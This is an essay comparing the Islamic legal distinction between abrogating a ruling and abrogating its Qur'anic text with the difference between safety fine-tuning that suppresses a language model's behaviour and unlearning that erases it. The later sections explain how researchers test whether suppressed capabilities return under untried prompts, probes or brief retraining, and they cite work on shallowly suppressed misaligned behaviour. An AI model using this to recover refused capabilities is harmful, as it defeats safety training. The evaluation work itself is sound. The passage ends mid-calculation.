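# Suppressed or erased: fine-tuned behaviour in language models and the Islamic legal distinction between lifting a ruling and lifting its text

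## What is being compared?

Naskh, usually translated as abrogation, is the doctrine in Islamic law that a later revelation can lift a ruling from an earlier one. Muslims hold that God revealed the Qur'an to Muhammad in portions over about two decades. When jurists found that two portions conflicted on a point of conduct, they treated the later one as binding. Classical writers also distinguished between lifting a ruling and removing its text. A verse can stay in the Qur'an, and Muslims can continue to recite it, after its legal force has ended. Many of these writers believed that other verses had lost their legal force and disappeared from the text as well.

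People who train AI language models deal with a distinction that looks similar. Safety training may teach a model to refuse requests for help with building a weapon, but the model may still be able to give that help under a different prompt or after a little more training. Some researchers therefore work on "unlearning", which means training or editing a model so that it loses the knowledge or ability. The proposed comparison pairs safety training with a verse that stays in the Qur'an without legal force, and unlearning with a verse that is no longer in the text.

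### Ruling and recitation

The Islamic legal distinction is between hukm and tilawa. Hukm, the ruling, is the legal effect of a text, such as making an act obligatory or forbidden. Tilawa, literally "recitation", is a passage's status as Qur'anic text. A passage with this status belongs in the mushaf, the written codex. Reciting it is an act of worship, and Muslims may use it in ritual prayer. A passage without this status may be true and remembered word for word, but it does not count as Qur'an for any of these purposes.

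Naskh, or abrogation, has a fairly strict definition in modern Sunni teaching. Anas al-Musa, in *What Are the Types of Abrogation (Naskh) in the Quran?*, an answer for the teaching site SeekersGuidance, defines it as the annulment of a text-based legal ruling by a later, contradictory ruling that is also based on a text. Jurists call the annulled ruling mansukh and the ruling that annuls it nasikh. On this definition, only practical rules can be abrogated, not beliefs about God or basic moral principles. A rule with a stated time limit expires rather than being abrogated.

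The definition is narrow enough that Al-Musa excludes the Qur'an's ban on alcohol, which popular accounts often describe as the abrogation of an earlier permission. He argues that no text had granted Muslims permission to drink. They drank by custom, and the verses narrowed that custom in steps without contradicting one another. He concedes that Ibn Abbas, a cousin of the Prophet and an early authority on the Qur'an, used the word naskh for the same sequence. Usage has never been uniform, and the historian John Burton opened his article *The exegesis of Q. 2* (1985) by complaining of the "greatest imaginable confusion" over what the term means.

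### Three modes and their standard examples

Textbooks classify abrogation by whether the ruling, the recitation, or both are lifted. Each of these three types has a standard example.

**Ruling-only abrogation** (naskh al-hukm duna al-tilawa) lifts the ruling and leaves the text in place. The usual example concerns widows. Verse 2:240 says that husbands should bequeath their wives a year's maintenance and that nobody should force the widows out. Verse 2:234 sets a widow's waiting period at four months and ten days. Jurists read the year in 2:240 as the older waiting period and hold that 2:234 replaced it. The replacement comes earlier in the Qur'an, but jurists don't see this as an obstacle because the codex does not follow the order of revelation. Both verses are in every copy of the Qur'an, and reciting either is worship.

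*Sahih al-Bukhari 4530* records an early exchange about this oddity. The report comes from one of the two most respected Sunni collections of hadith (reports about the Prophet and his companions). In it, Ibn al-Zubayr asks Uthman, the third caliph, who was then overseeing the collection of the Qur'an, why he would write down verse 2:240 when another verse has abrogated it. Uthman answers that he will not shift anything from its place. He does not dispute that the ruling has lapsed, but he does not see that as a reason to change the text.

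Burton disputes even this example in *The Collection of the Quran* (1977). He argues that 2:234 and 2:240 deal with different subjects and need not conflict, since a woman could wait four months before remarrying and still have a right to a year's maintenance. He nonetheless regards ruling-only abrogation as the only mode that fits the ordinary English meaning of "abrogation". It is also the mode that jurists dispute least of the three.

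**Full abrogation** (naskh al-hukm wa-l-tilawa) lifts ruling and text together. In Islamic law, a woman who breastfeeds another woman's child enough times creates a family tie that bars marriage between the child and her relatives, much as a blood tie would. In *Sahih Muslim 1452a*, from one of the two most respected hadith collections, the Prophet's wife Aisha relates that the Qur'an once set the number at ten sucklings, that a rule of five then replaced it, and that people were still reciting the words when the Prophet died. The Qur'an today has no verse on ten sucklings, and nobody applies that number on its authority. The commentary at IslamContent, a site of translated hadith, accordingly treats the wording and the ruling of the ten-suckling verse as lifted together.

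The five-suckling verse is also missing from the codex. *Sahih Muslim* files the report under a heading that endorses five feedings as the threshold. For jurists who follow that number, the verse's text was lifted but its ruling remains, so Aisha's single sentence contains examples of two different modes.

**Text-only abrogation** (naskh al-tilawa duna al-hukm) removes the text and leaves the ruling in force. The standard example is a reported verse that prescribed stoning for married adulterers. In *Sahih Muslim 1691a*, Umar, the second caliph, says from the Prophet's pulpit that God sent down a verse of stoning, that the community recited and memorised it, and that the Prophet and his successors carried out the penalty. He fears that people will one day look for the penalty in the Book of God, fail to find it and abandon a duty. In a version on the site Hadith Unlocked, Umar also says that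 he would have written the verse into the Book if people would not have accused him of adding to it.

### How firm the examples are

The widow's verses can still be read in the Qur'an, but claims of full and text-only abrogation depend on reports about words that are no longer there. Muslim scholars have long disagreed over how much those reports can prove.

Doubt about the sucklings report is old. The eighth-century jurist Malik ibn Anas included it in his law book, the *Muwatta*, in the chapter *Suckling*, and added a single comment: "One does not act on this." Al-Musa regards full abrogation as logically possible but holds that it never happened. Israr Ahmad Khan, in *Classification of Abrogation in the Qur'an* (2006), tested the reports behind both modes in the two ways usual in hadith criticism, by the reliability of the chain of narrators and by the plausibility of the content. He found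 the chain of the sucklings report sound and rejected the content. If people still recited the replacement verse when the Prophet died, he argues, it ought to be in the Qur'an now, because the Qur'an now is the one the Prophet left. (Khan's English has "foster relatives" where other translators have sucklings, but his objection does not depend on the difference.)

Khan raises three more objections to the stoning verse. One chain of transmission he examines includes a narrator whom an early critic classed as weak. In another version, the companion Zayd ibn Thabit says only that he heard the Prophet speak the words, which could have been either a verse or a saying of the Prophet's own. A longer form of Zayd's report has Umar commenting on the verse while scribes were copying the Qur'an under Uthman, but by Khan's dating Umar had died the year before that work began.

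Another difficulty is that the penalty may not come from the Qur'an. According to the notes to *The exegesis of Q. 2*, Malik allowed that stoning might come from the Torah, from a lost verse of the Qur'an, or from the Sunna (the Prophet's own practice). If it came from the Sunna, the ruling never depended on a Qur'anic verse, so its survival is not evidence that a verse can lose its text while its ruling stays in force.

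Scholars also disagree about how many modes there are. Khan, an opponent of the doctrine, writes that most classical specialists in Qur'anic studies supported all three. Burton writes that the majority of Muslims acknowledged only two, and he treats text-only abrogation as a later development with a separate origin. Al-Musa also holds that only two occurred, but not the same two, since he accepts the stoning verse and denies that any verse lost both text and ruling. Text-only abrogation fits poorly with his own definition of naskh as the annulment of a ruling, because the ruling survives. Burton's explanation is that the three formulas developed separately, to meet different needs, and that scholars later grouped them together.

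### Weights and training

A language model is a neural network, which is a very long calculation. It takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write an answer, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Billions of stored numbers, called weights, determine how the calculation runs and hold whatever the network has learned. They contain no list of facts or sentences in which an engineer could find and delete items.

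Training means changing the weights. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the weights start out random and the network works through an enormous body of text. At each position the training program compares the network's prediction with the token that really came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the real token more probable. In symbols, the program tries to reduce the loss

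L(w) = −Σ log p_w(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where w stands for the weights, x_t for the token at position t, and p_w for the probability that the network assigns to that token given everything before it. A confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to the loss, and a confident wrong one adds a great deal. To lower it across billions of pages, the network has to pick up grammar, facts, styles and languages, including a good deal that its developers might prefer it had not.

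Fine-tuning is further training of the finished network on a much narrower set of material. One method uses examples. People write or select prompts together with the answers they want, and the program reduces the same loss as before, usually counting only the tokens of the answers. Another method uses rewards. The model produces answers of its own, a person or a second program scores them, and training shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, so that the program maximises

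J(w) = average of r(x, y) − β · D(p_w, p_0).

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, D measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model p_0, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty stops the model from losing its general abilities as it is trained to score highly. This kind of fine-tuning is therefore designed to leave most of the model as it was.

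In safety fine-tuning, developers use these methods to prevent unwanted behaviour. They may train the model on examples of refusals or give low scores to harmful answers.

### Capability and behaviour

Take a harmless case. A model has gone through pretraining on English and French text, and when someone asks it a question in French it answers in French. Its developers want answers in English only. They could fine-tune it on a few thousand questions, some of them French, each with an English answer. Or they could let it answer freely and give a score of 1 to English answers and 0 to the rest. Suppose that before this training 98 of every 100 French questions got a French answer, and that afterwards none does. (The figures are invented.)

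The count measures behaviour, which is what a model does on a given range of inputs. Here the inputs are ordinary questions in French, and the model has stopped answering them in French. Capability is what the model can do under some input or after a little extra training, and a count of zero doesn't show whether the model can still write French. It must still process French to some extent, because it gives sensible English replies to French questions, but writing French is a further ability. If the model writes fluent French when asked to translate a paragraph, or after a short round of retraining, it had the capability all along. The fall in French answers was then suppression, meaning that the behaviour stopped while the capability remained.

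If instead no prompt brings the French back, and teaching the model to write it again takes as much text and computing as teaching it the first time, the training erased it. Results between suppression and erasure are also possible. A model might recover French with a tenth of the original text and computing, or recover everyday French but never literary French. A tester who looked only at replies to ordinary questions would also count zero French answers from a third model that had seen only English in pretraining.

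### The comparison in a table

The modes of abrogation fit a grid with the text on one side and the ruling on the other.

| | Ruling in force | Ruling not in force |
|---|---|---|
| **Text in the Qur'an** | An ordinary legal verse, such as 2:234 on the widow's waiting period | Ruling-only abrogation: 2:240 on the widow's year |
| **Text not in the Qur'an** | Text-only abrogation: the reported stoning verse | Full abrogation: the reported verse on ten sucklings |

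The proposed counterpart for models replaces text in the grid with capability, and ruling with behaviour. It is a hypothesis to be tested.

| | Behaviour occurs | Behaviour does not occur |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability in the weights** | The bilingual model before fine-tuning, answering in French | Suppression: the supposed effect of safety fine-tuning |
| **Capability not in the weights** | No obvious counterpart | Erasure: the aim of unlearning |

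Experiments can check the claims in the right-hand column. They might show that safety fine-tuning destroys more than it appears to, or that unlearning hides what it was meant to remove. The empty cell raises a different kind of question, which is whether it is sound to pair text with capability and ruling with behaviour. A community can keep applying a rule whose text it no longer recites, because people remember the rule and hand down the practice. A model that has lost the capability to write French has nothing comparable to fall back on, unless someone supplies the French from outside, for instance in a phrasebook it can copy from. Both literatures need to address whether the pairing is sound, because experiments alone cannot settle it.

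The word "suppression" can mislead readers of both literatures. Burton uses it for full abrogation, in which wording and ruling both disappear. He calls ruling-only abrogation "supersession", because a later ruling replaces an earlier one whose words survive. Machine-learning researchers call a behaviour suppressed when the underlying capability is still there, which puts it in the same cell as the widow's year. They would call Burton's "suppression" erasure. Burton's own usage is not perfectly consistent. At one point he glosses ruling-only abrogation as the suppression "of the earlier ruling alone", before adding that this can only mean its supersession.

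## How did jurists defend lifting a ruling while keeping its text?

The grid of modes is based on the assumption that God can lift either a verse or its ruling and leave the other in place. Most writers on usul al-fiqh, the theory of how jurists derive rulings from their sources, accepted this, but they had to argue for it. A minority objected that a legal text exists to make a ruling known, so a text without its ruling would mislead people or be of no use to them.

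Two of the fuller treatments come from theologians of rival schools who agree about abrogation more than one would expect. Abu al-Husayn al-Basri (died 1044) was a Mu'tazili. The Mu'tazila held that acts are good or bad in themselves, that people can often tell which by reason, and that God commands only what benefits people. Sayf al-Din al-Amidi (died 1233) was an Ash'ari, and Ash'aris held that an act is good because God commands it.

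### Two rulings in one verse

Al-Amidi argues that a Qur'anic verse involves two rulings, one on reciting it and one on what it commands or forbids. Muslims may recite the verse, and God rewards them for it. Al-Amidi cites a saying of the Prophet that promises ten good deeds for every letter. Permission and reward are legal matters, so recitation has its own ruling. Something that benefits people at one time can harm them at another, and the two rulings need not become harmful at the same time. God can therefore lift both together or either one alone.

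Al-Basri reaches the same conclusion by describing recitation and obedience as two acts of worship. The widow in verse 2:240 can wait out the year without reciting the verse, or recite it without waiting, and God can forbid or stop requiring either act without changing the ruling on the other.

This also reconciles text-only abrogation with al-Musa's definition of naskh. Al-Basri says that when God withdraws the wording of a passage, He ends the status of its recitation as worship, which is itself a ruling. On this account, every mode of abrogation lifts at least one ruling, so the definition can cover the stoning verse.

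Islamic law restricts people in a state of ritual impurity from touching or reciting the Qur'an. Al-Amidi reports that theorists wavered over whether these restrictions still cover words whose recitation God has lifted, and he leans towards saying that they do. It is hard to see how his own argument supports this, since the purity rules protect the Qur'an and these words no longer count as Qur'an.

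### The objection that a text is only a sign

Al-Amidi attributes the opposing view to a fringe group among the Mu'tazila. He names none of them and gives their case in his own words. They argued that a verse cannot keep its recitation and lose its ruling, just as nothing can have knowledge without being a knower, or have motion without being in motion.

They also objected to each kind of separation. If the ruling is lifted and the text stays, they argued, readers will believe that the ruling still binds them, and a wise lawgiver would not lead people into a false belief. The remaining text would also serve no purpose, and nothing in the Qur'an can be purposeless. If the text is lifted and the ruling stays, they said, people will wrongly conclude that the ruling was lifted too, since they knew it through the verse. Lifting the text would also be pointless, because it would neither establish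 a ruling nor lift one.

Al-Amidi first rejects the comparison. Being a knower, he says, is nothing more than having knowledge, so the example does not contain two things that could be inseparable. His main reply is that a verse is a sign that a ruling has begun, and the ruling does not need the verse to continue. Either one can therefore be lifted later while the other remains.

Al-Basri uses an example to show how a ruling can outlast its text. If the Prophet says that a man called Zayd will live for a hundred years, Zayd goes on living after the words have ended. The widow's year is the reverse case, in which the text remains after its ruling has been lifted, and here al-Basri needs a different argument. He says the verse indicated its ruling for all times on the condition that nothing came to oppose it, just as a general statement covers every case unless other evidence makes an exception.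 When an opposing verse is revealed, the condition fails, but the older verse has not become false.

One objection is that keeping the text misleads readers who do not know that an opposing verse exists. Al-Amidi answers that God would mislead them only if He had left no evidence of the abrogation. A trained jurist can find the evidence, and a layperson's duty is to follow a trained jurist. This meets the objection, but only as long as there are scholars who know which verses no longer apply and who more or less agree. Somebody who has only the codex cannot tell that verse 2:240 has lapsed, particularly as its replacement comes six verses earlier.

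Al-Amidi and al-Basri respond differently to the charge that keeping a verse without its ruling is pointless. Al-Amidi denies that God's acts have to serve a purpose people can recognise, and adds that God may know of a benefit He has not revealed. Al-Basri could not easily make the first argument, because he thought God's commands aim at people's good. He points instead to the Qur'an's accounts of past nations, which Muslims recite as worship even though they never contained a ruling. He argues that a verse that has lost its ruling can be recited in the same way, and would object only to a duty to recite words that nobody understands.

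Al-Basri, a Mu'tazili, sided with the majority. He accepted all three modes and gave the usual example of each, though he allowed that the stoning verse might have been revelation that never had a place in the codex. He also argued from a premise that mattered to the Mu'tazila, that the benefit of an act can change with time. Whoever the dissenters were, not everyone in the school shared their view, and it did not follow from the school's principles.

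### Reasons for keeping the words

Badr al-Din al-Zarkashi (died 1392), who wrote a standard handbook of the Qur'anic sciences, gives two reasons for keeping the text of a lifted ruling. The first is worship, which covers every case. He says that Muslims recite the Qur'an both to learn its rulings and because it is God's speech, and that the reward for reciting it remains when a ruling has gone. The second is gratitude, since abrogation mostly makes things easier and the old words remind people of the hardship God has spared them.

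The widow's year fits this second reason, since the later rule shortened her wait. But al-Amidi lists several changes in which the later rule was harder. Muslims could at first choose between fasting in Ramadan and paying a ransom, and later they had to fast. Flogging or stoning replaced confinement at home as the punishment for unlawful sex. Nobody reads the earlier verses in these cases as a reminder of relief, and al-Zarkashi allows for such exceptions by saying "mostly".

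Parrott (2018), in *Abrogated rulings in the Qur'an*, offers a more practical reason. He writes for the Yaqeen Institute, which publishes research for a general Muslim readership, and his aim is partly to defend the Qur'an against the charge that it contradicts itself. The superseded verses, he argues, preserve the order in which the law developed, and later generations can learn from that order how to bring in a demanding rule by stages. He uses the verses on alcohol, which discourage drinking, then forbid praying while drunk, then forbid drink altogether. (Al-Musa would not count these as abrogation in the first place.)

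The appeal to worship also seems to give a reason never to withdraw any of God's words, if reciting them is always worthwhile. Al-Basri's theory allows for an answer, because recitation too can be beneficial at one time and harmful at another. But he does not explain what harm there was in continuing to recite the verse on ten sucklings.

### Did the ruling end, or did someone end it?

Suppose God commands people to pray at noon every day, and after a month tells them to stop. The later command may have ended a duty that would otherwise have continued. Theorists called this raf' (lifting). Or God may have meant the duty to last a month from the beginning, and the later command was only how people learned this. They called this bayan (disclosure).

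The legal theorist Abu Talib, in *حقيقة النسخ بين الرفع والبيان دراسة أصولية مقارنة*, a comparative study of this dispute, explains that the disagreement is narrow. Everyone accepts that the old ruling no longer applies and that people know this through the later text. They disagree about whether the later text ended the old ruling. Al-Baqillani, al-Ghazali and Ibn al-Hajib were among those who said it did. Al-Juwayni, al-Razi and the Mu'tazila held that the ruling had simply reached its end.

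God's foreknowledge gives a reason to favour disclosure. If God issues a permanent command and then withdraws it, He seems to have changed His mind. Theologians called this bada' and thought it impossible for God, since it implies that He learned something. And if God knew all along that the command would end on a certain day, it was always going to end then, so the later verse did not lift anything.

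Al-Amidi replies that God knew the command would end by being abrogated, not that it would run out by itself. If the abrogation had not been needed, God's knowledge would have been wrong. Al-Amidi compares abrogation to a doctor prescribing a drug at one stage of an illness and forbidding it at another, to show that it involves no change of mind.

Supporters of lifting also argued from ordinary language. "Pray at noon every day", withdrawn a month later, does not seem to mean the same as "pray at noon every day for a month", yet on the disclosure view the two are equivalent. Al-Tabrizi, in an argument that Abu Talib reproduces, compares a jar that falls apart with age to a jar that somebody smashes. Both jars are gone, but only the smashed one had an end imposed on it. Al-Qarafi objected that if the ruling had been certain to be permanent, abrogation would have been impossible. If its permanence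 was not certain, he argued, the smashed jar is comparable only to what people had believed about the ruling.

Al-Razi's argument is more abstract. An old ruling and a new one that contradicts it cannot both hold, but he saw no reason why the new ruling should remove the old one, when the old one could equally well prevent the new one from taking effect. Al-Naqshawani replied that this depends on the strength of the causes, just as a source of heat warms a cold body only if it is strong enough.

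Several Hanafi jurists, including al-Bazdawi, took an intermediate position and explained it with the example of a murder. The victim dies at the time God had appointed, so from God's side the killing only shows when that time was. From the human side, the killer has cut a life short and is liable for it. Similarly, abrogation discloses from God's side when the ruling was due to end, and from the human side it changes the law. This reconciles much of the two views, but its account of what really ended the ruling is still the disclosure view, with an explanation of why abrogation looks like a change.

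Abu Talib thinks the dispute has practical consequences, and his clearest example is a command that God withdraws before anyone has had time to obey it. This is no more puzzling than any other case if abrogation lifts a ruling, but it is difficult to explain if abrogation discloses that a ruling's term has ended, because no term has yet run. Al-Basri thinks such a withdrawal is impossible, because if God commanded a prayer for sunset and then forbade it at noon, He would have commanded and forbidden the same act. The obvious counterexample is Abraham, whom God told to sacrifice his son and then stopped. Al-Basri therefore suggests that God had commanded only the preparations, which Abraham carried out. He also records a suggestion that Abraham did cut, and that God healed each cut as he made it.

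The two disputes are less closely linked than this suggests. Abu Talib lists al-Sayrafi both among the supporters of lifting and among those who rejected abrogation before the time for action.

Al-Basri defines abrogation as removing "the like of" the established ruling. Each day's duty is separate, and the later text prevents further duties of the same kind without undoing the earlier ones. By this definition, the people who obeyed the old rule were right to do so, and its text remains an accurate record of what God required of them.

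### "Cause to be forgotten" or "defer"

Jurists most often cite Qur'an 2:106 for the doctrine. In it, God says that whenever He abrogates an *aya* or causes it to be forgotten, He brings one that is better or similar. "Causes it to be forgotten" translates the reading *nunsiha*. The other established reading, *nansa'ha*, means "We defer it".

*Aya* is also ambiguous. It can mean a verse of the Qur'an or a sign, including a miracle. Auda (2004), in *"Abrogation of Rulings" Methodology*, shows that the verse's meaning depends on how its ambiguous words are read together. If God abrogates or defers miracles, the verse means that Muhammad did not receive some of the miracles granted to earlier prophets, and it has nothing to do with law. If God abrogates verses or makes people forget them, it concerns wording that is no longer in the Qur'an. Auda notes that most scholars prefer this second interpretation,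 and that jurists nevertheless cite the verse to support the lifting of rulings whose wording remains.

Al-Amidi's own use of the verse supports the complaint. He argues against people who deny abrogation by saying that 2:106 must concern rulings, because all of the Qur'an is equally good and one verse can be "better" than another only in what it requires of people. Later he defends the claim that God can lift a ruling without replacing it. His opponents object that 2:106 promises a replacement, and he replies that the promise concerns the wording of verses, not their rulings. This is only the first of several fallback replies, but it contradicts his earlier argument.

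Al-Zarkashi built on the reading "defer". In a passage that Parrott quotes, he complains that commentators see abrogation in the Qur'an where a ruling has only been "postponed and delayed", or where one verse limits or clarifies another. For example, the Muslims had to bear injury patiently while they were few and weak, and God deferred the command to fight until they were strong. Many commentators held that this command had abrogated the verses on patience, but al-Zarkashi argued that each instruction applies in its own circumstances. He called such a ruling munsa' (deferred). People move to another ruling when the reason for it no longer holds, and go back to it when the reason returns. He reserved the term "abrogation" for removing a ruling so completely that nobody may ever act on it again.

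This saves the patience verses from cancellation, but it ties them to weakness, and a modern reader may ask what happens when the weakness ends. Parrott and Auda appeal to a different circumstance when reading verse 9:5, the "verse of the sword", which orders Muslims to fight the idolaters wherever they find them. Parrott points to the surrounding verses, which say that these idolaters broke their treaties and attacked first, and that Muslims must protect any of them who ask for protection. In his reading, the command depends on aggression by the other side, however strong the Muslims are.

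### Could a lifted ruling return?

Under abrogation in the strict sense, only God can bring a ruling back, through a new revelation. Al-Amidi holds that reason allows God to abrogate Islamic law itself, but he rules this out because the Qur'an calls Muhammad the seal of the prophets and the Prophet said that no prophet would follow him. On this view, the set of abrogated rulings has been closed since the Prophet's death. No jurist can reinstate the widow's year, whether God lifted it or let its term run out.

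Legal theorists also recognise lapses that are not abrogation, and many of these reverse. A person who is asleep or insane has no duty to pray, and Abu Talib explains that theorists excluded such cases from the definition of naskh because they are conditions of the person, some of which pass. The daily fast of Ramadan ends at sunset, and al-Amidi says that permission to eat afterwards abrogates nothing, since the duty never extended into the night. The duty to fast applies again the next morning. A deferred ruling is a lapse of this kind, and it comes back without a new revelation because God never cancelled it.

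Whether a ruling can return therefore depends on how jurists classified its disappearance, and they did not always agree. Verse 58:12 told believers to give charity before speaking privately with the Prophet, and 58:13 released them from this duty. Al-Amidi reports an objection that this was not abrogation, because the duty had served to expose hypocrites and lapsed once it had done so. He answers that the reason for a duty should be presumed to persist unless there is evidence that it has gone. Moreover, according to transmitted reports, only Ali, the Prophet's cousin, ever gave the charity, so the objection would imply that every other companion was a hypocrite.

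The same objectors argued that the widow's one-year waiting period had been narrowed but not lifted, because a widow whose pregnancy lasted a year would still have to wait that long. Al-Amidi replied that the year had once applied to every widow, pregnant or not, and that this duty had been lifted entirely.

Auda would let far more rulings return. He proposes that wherever the reason for an old ruling is known, the ruling should become valid again if the reason recurs. He cites the Prophet's decision to let some new converts, both individuals and groups, pray twice a day until they were used to the final rule of five daily prayers. Auda also appeals to a Hanafi definition of abrogation that includes rulings issued for a particular reason. But as he describes that definition, the cancellation is permanent once the reason has gone, and the idea that the ruling can return is his own addition.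 Parrott, more cautiously, says the lesson of the earlier alcohol verses could apply again to an addict for whom sudden withdrawal would be dangerous, while total abstinence remains the general rule.

Al-Amidi's account of reasoning by analogy contains a reply to Auda, although he developed it for a different purpose. He warns against attaching a ruling directly to a purpose that is hidden or varies from person to person. For example, Islamic law gives travellers certain concessions to spare them hardship, but a porter working in his home town gets none, even if he suffers more than a traveller who covers a few miles a day in comfort. The concessions attach to travel because it is easier to verify than hardship. If a ruling revived whenever its reason recurred, someone would have to decide how weak a community must be before patience becomes its duty again, which is the sort of judgement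 this approach tries to avoid.

### Those who deny abrogation, or nearly all of it

Al-Amidi names one Muslim dissenter, Abu Muslim al-Isfahani (died 934), who accepted that abrogation was conceivable but denied that revelation contained any. Those who denied abrogation within the Qur'an relied on verse 41:42, according to which falsehood cannot reach the Qur'an from any side. Al-Amidi answered that abrogation doesn't falsify a verse, because God always intended the ruling to stop and stopping it carries out the verse's purpose. He also appealed to consensus, saying the early Muslims agreed that later rulings had replaced several earlier ones, including the duty to pray towards Jerusalem.

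Auda disputes the evidence for that tradition. He searched the Qur'an and nine major hadith collections for the abrogation of rulings, and found it in about forty contexts in the hadith. The Prophet did not speak of abrogation in any of them. A companion or later commentator always made the claim, to explain two texts that seemed to him to conflict, and in most cases other scholars disagreed. For example, Ibn Abbas held that the verses on inheritance had abrogated the verse on bequests to parents and close relatives, but later scholars pointed out that a person can leave a reasonable bequest and have the rest divided by the inheritance rules.

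Some of the disagreement comes from vocabulary. Parrott cites classical scholars who said that the first generations used naskh for any change to a rule, including an exception. Ibn Abbas said that permission to enter uninhabited houses "abrogated" the ban on entering other people's houses without leave, though the ban still applied to inhabited ones. Later readers who took the word in its strict sense produced very long lists of abrogations. According to Auda, commentators held that verse 9:5 alone cancelled more than two hundred others. Parrott counts al-Nahhas, Ibn al-Jawzi and al-Suyuti among the scholars who accepted only about twenty abrogations in the whole Qur'an. A layperson who follows a trained jurist, as al-Amidi recommends, will get very different answers depending on the jurist.

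None of this settles every case. Uthman's answer to Ibn al-Zubayr shows that the idea was circulating among the companions, but it is a companion's opinion and not the Prophet's, so Auda could set it aside with the rest. He would find it harder to set aside passages in which the later verse refers to the earlier one, such as the release from charity in 58:13 and the reduced duty to fight in 8:66. In 8:65, God tells the believers that twenty steadfast fighters will overcome two hundred, which jurists read as a duty to stand against odds of ten to one. In 8:66, He says that He has now lightened their burden because He knows there is weakness in them, and He reduces the odds to two to one. Readers could see that the rule had changed without having to imagine a contradiction. Auda's article does not discuss either passage.

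Al-Amidi counts the change of odds among the agreed abrogations. But the verse gives weakness as the reason for the relief, so someone who reasons as al-Zarkashi did about patience could take the two ratios as rulings for two conditions of the community. The duty to stand against ten would then apply again once the community regained its strength.

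## How can one tell a suppressed behaviour from an erased one?

Jurists identified the kind of lapse a ruling had undergone and inferred from that whether it could return. Researchers who study language models have to reason in the opposite direction, because nothing in the weights marks a behaviour as suppressed or erased. They try to bring the behaviour back and judge from how easily it returns. Their four main tests are observing the model's outputs, looking for traces of the behaviour in its internal activity, retraining the model, and comparing it with a model that never saw the material.

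### A model that lost its German

One recent experiment used all four. It was modelled on children adopted abroad, who usually lose their birth language, though some later relearn its sounds faster than other people do. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) used speech recognisers, which are neural networks that turn recordings into text. They trained a network on German for 8,400 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights), then switched abruptly to French and never returned to German.

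They measured how often the network correctly predicted the next piece of a word from the recording and the preceding text. To test its German fairly, they reattached the part that had produced German text before the switch to French. Within 4,000 training steps on French, accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9%. It was 25.4% when they replaced the recording with shuffled input, so the network was getting almost nothing from the German audio. Its French ended up as good as that of a network trained only on French.

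Judging by its outputs, this network appears to have lost its German, but as with the model that stopped answering in French, failure on the inputs tried does not prove that the capability is gone. Some doubt remains even about those inputs, because getting no French answers to 1,000 questions is still compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 1,000.

The choice of inputs matters more than their number. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained models to ignore misleading hints. The training usually worked far better when hints appeared in the same position as in the training examples than when they came at the end of the prompt. A tester who tried only the trained position would have overestimated how well the training worked. This fits the finding in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*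 (2026) that fine-tuning on examples often suppresses behaviour only shallowly.

### Looking inside with a probe

As a network processes an input, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact about the input from these activations, without changing the network's weights. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, whether or not it affects the output.

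Plantinga and colleagues trained a probe to name the German speech sound in each short slice of a recording. In the early layers, it did better on a network previously trained on German than on one trained only on French. The French-only baseline is needed because French and German share many sounds, so a probe can name plenty of German sounds from the activations of a network that was never trained on German. A network trained on English before French also beat the baseline, so some of what the probe found was common to English and German. Across all the language combinations the researchers tried, the probe did better still on networks that had been trained on the tested language itself.

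A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information, because the probe is trained separately and may have learned to pick out a pattern that has no effect on later layers. A probe can also fail when the information is still present. The usual kind, a linear probe, only computes weighted sums of the activations, so it can miss anything the network stores nonlinearly.

Even a nearly perfect probe score is a poor guide to how quickly a behaviour will come back. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied networks that stopped producing certain patterns long before they lost their internal representations of them. They found that relearning had already begun to slow while a probe could still read those representations almost without error.

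Plantinga and colleagues trained the network on German again to test whether the German traces had any effect or were "merely residual imprints".

### Ebbinghaus and savings

The relearning test is much older than neural networks. In 1879 and 1880 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, testing himself, memorised lists of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without a mistake. After a delay, he relearned the same lists to the same standard. In *Memory* (1885), he compared the work of relearning with the work of learning from scratch to measure how much he had forgotten and how much remained. Relearning took about a third less work after a day and a fifth less after a month. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) reports similar results from one subject who spent 70 hours learning and relearning lists.

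For a language model, savings can be defined as

S = 1 − T_s/T_0,

where T_s is the amount of training a suppressed model needs to regain the behaviour and T_0 is the amount needed by a model that never had it. Ebbinghaus could time his own first learning. A language model acquires most of its capabilities in pretraining, mixed in with everything else, and nobody can say how many steps any one of them took. T_0 therefore has to come from a second model, ideally one that differs from the first only in never having had the behaviour.

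Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the model that never had the behaviour takes 2,000 steps to learn it.

| Steps the suppressed model needs (T_s) | Savings (S) | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | Almost everything was still there |
| 2,000 | 0 | Earlier learning gives no net advantage |
| 2,600 | −0.3 | The suppressed model is slower than a beginner |

In the speech experiment, the network that had lost its German returned to 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only network, so S was about 0.14. The researchers also exchanged groups of layers between the two networks before retraining them. Exchanging the early layers, where the probe had found the clearest traces, narrowed the gap in learning speed the most, so the traces helped somewhat with relearning. But 0.14 is far below 0.95, and this network had to relearn most of its German.

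### How savings can be negative

The value can be negative, even though no model can retain less than nothing, because the two models start from different probabilities of the behaviour. A model that never had the behaviour has had no training against it, whereas fine-tuning has pushed the probability far down in the suppressed model. Retraining the suppressed model has to undo that as well as restore whatever was lost.

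Luo and colleagues saw this happen with the simplest rules of an artificial grammar. A network with random weights learned these rules in very few steps, while a network that had learned them and was then fine-tuned without them took longer to relearn them. This comparison used a single random seed. Animals show a milder version of the effect. *Action selection performance of a reconfigurable basal ganglia inspired model* (2012) cites studies in which the longer experimenters had spent extinguishing a response, the longer animals took to regain it.

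A simple calculation shows how much this complicates the reading of S. Suppose that what the model has kept saves it R steps, and that undoing the suppression costs it U steps. Then T_s = T_0 − R + U, and

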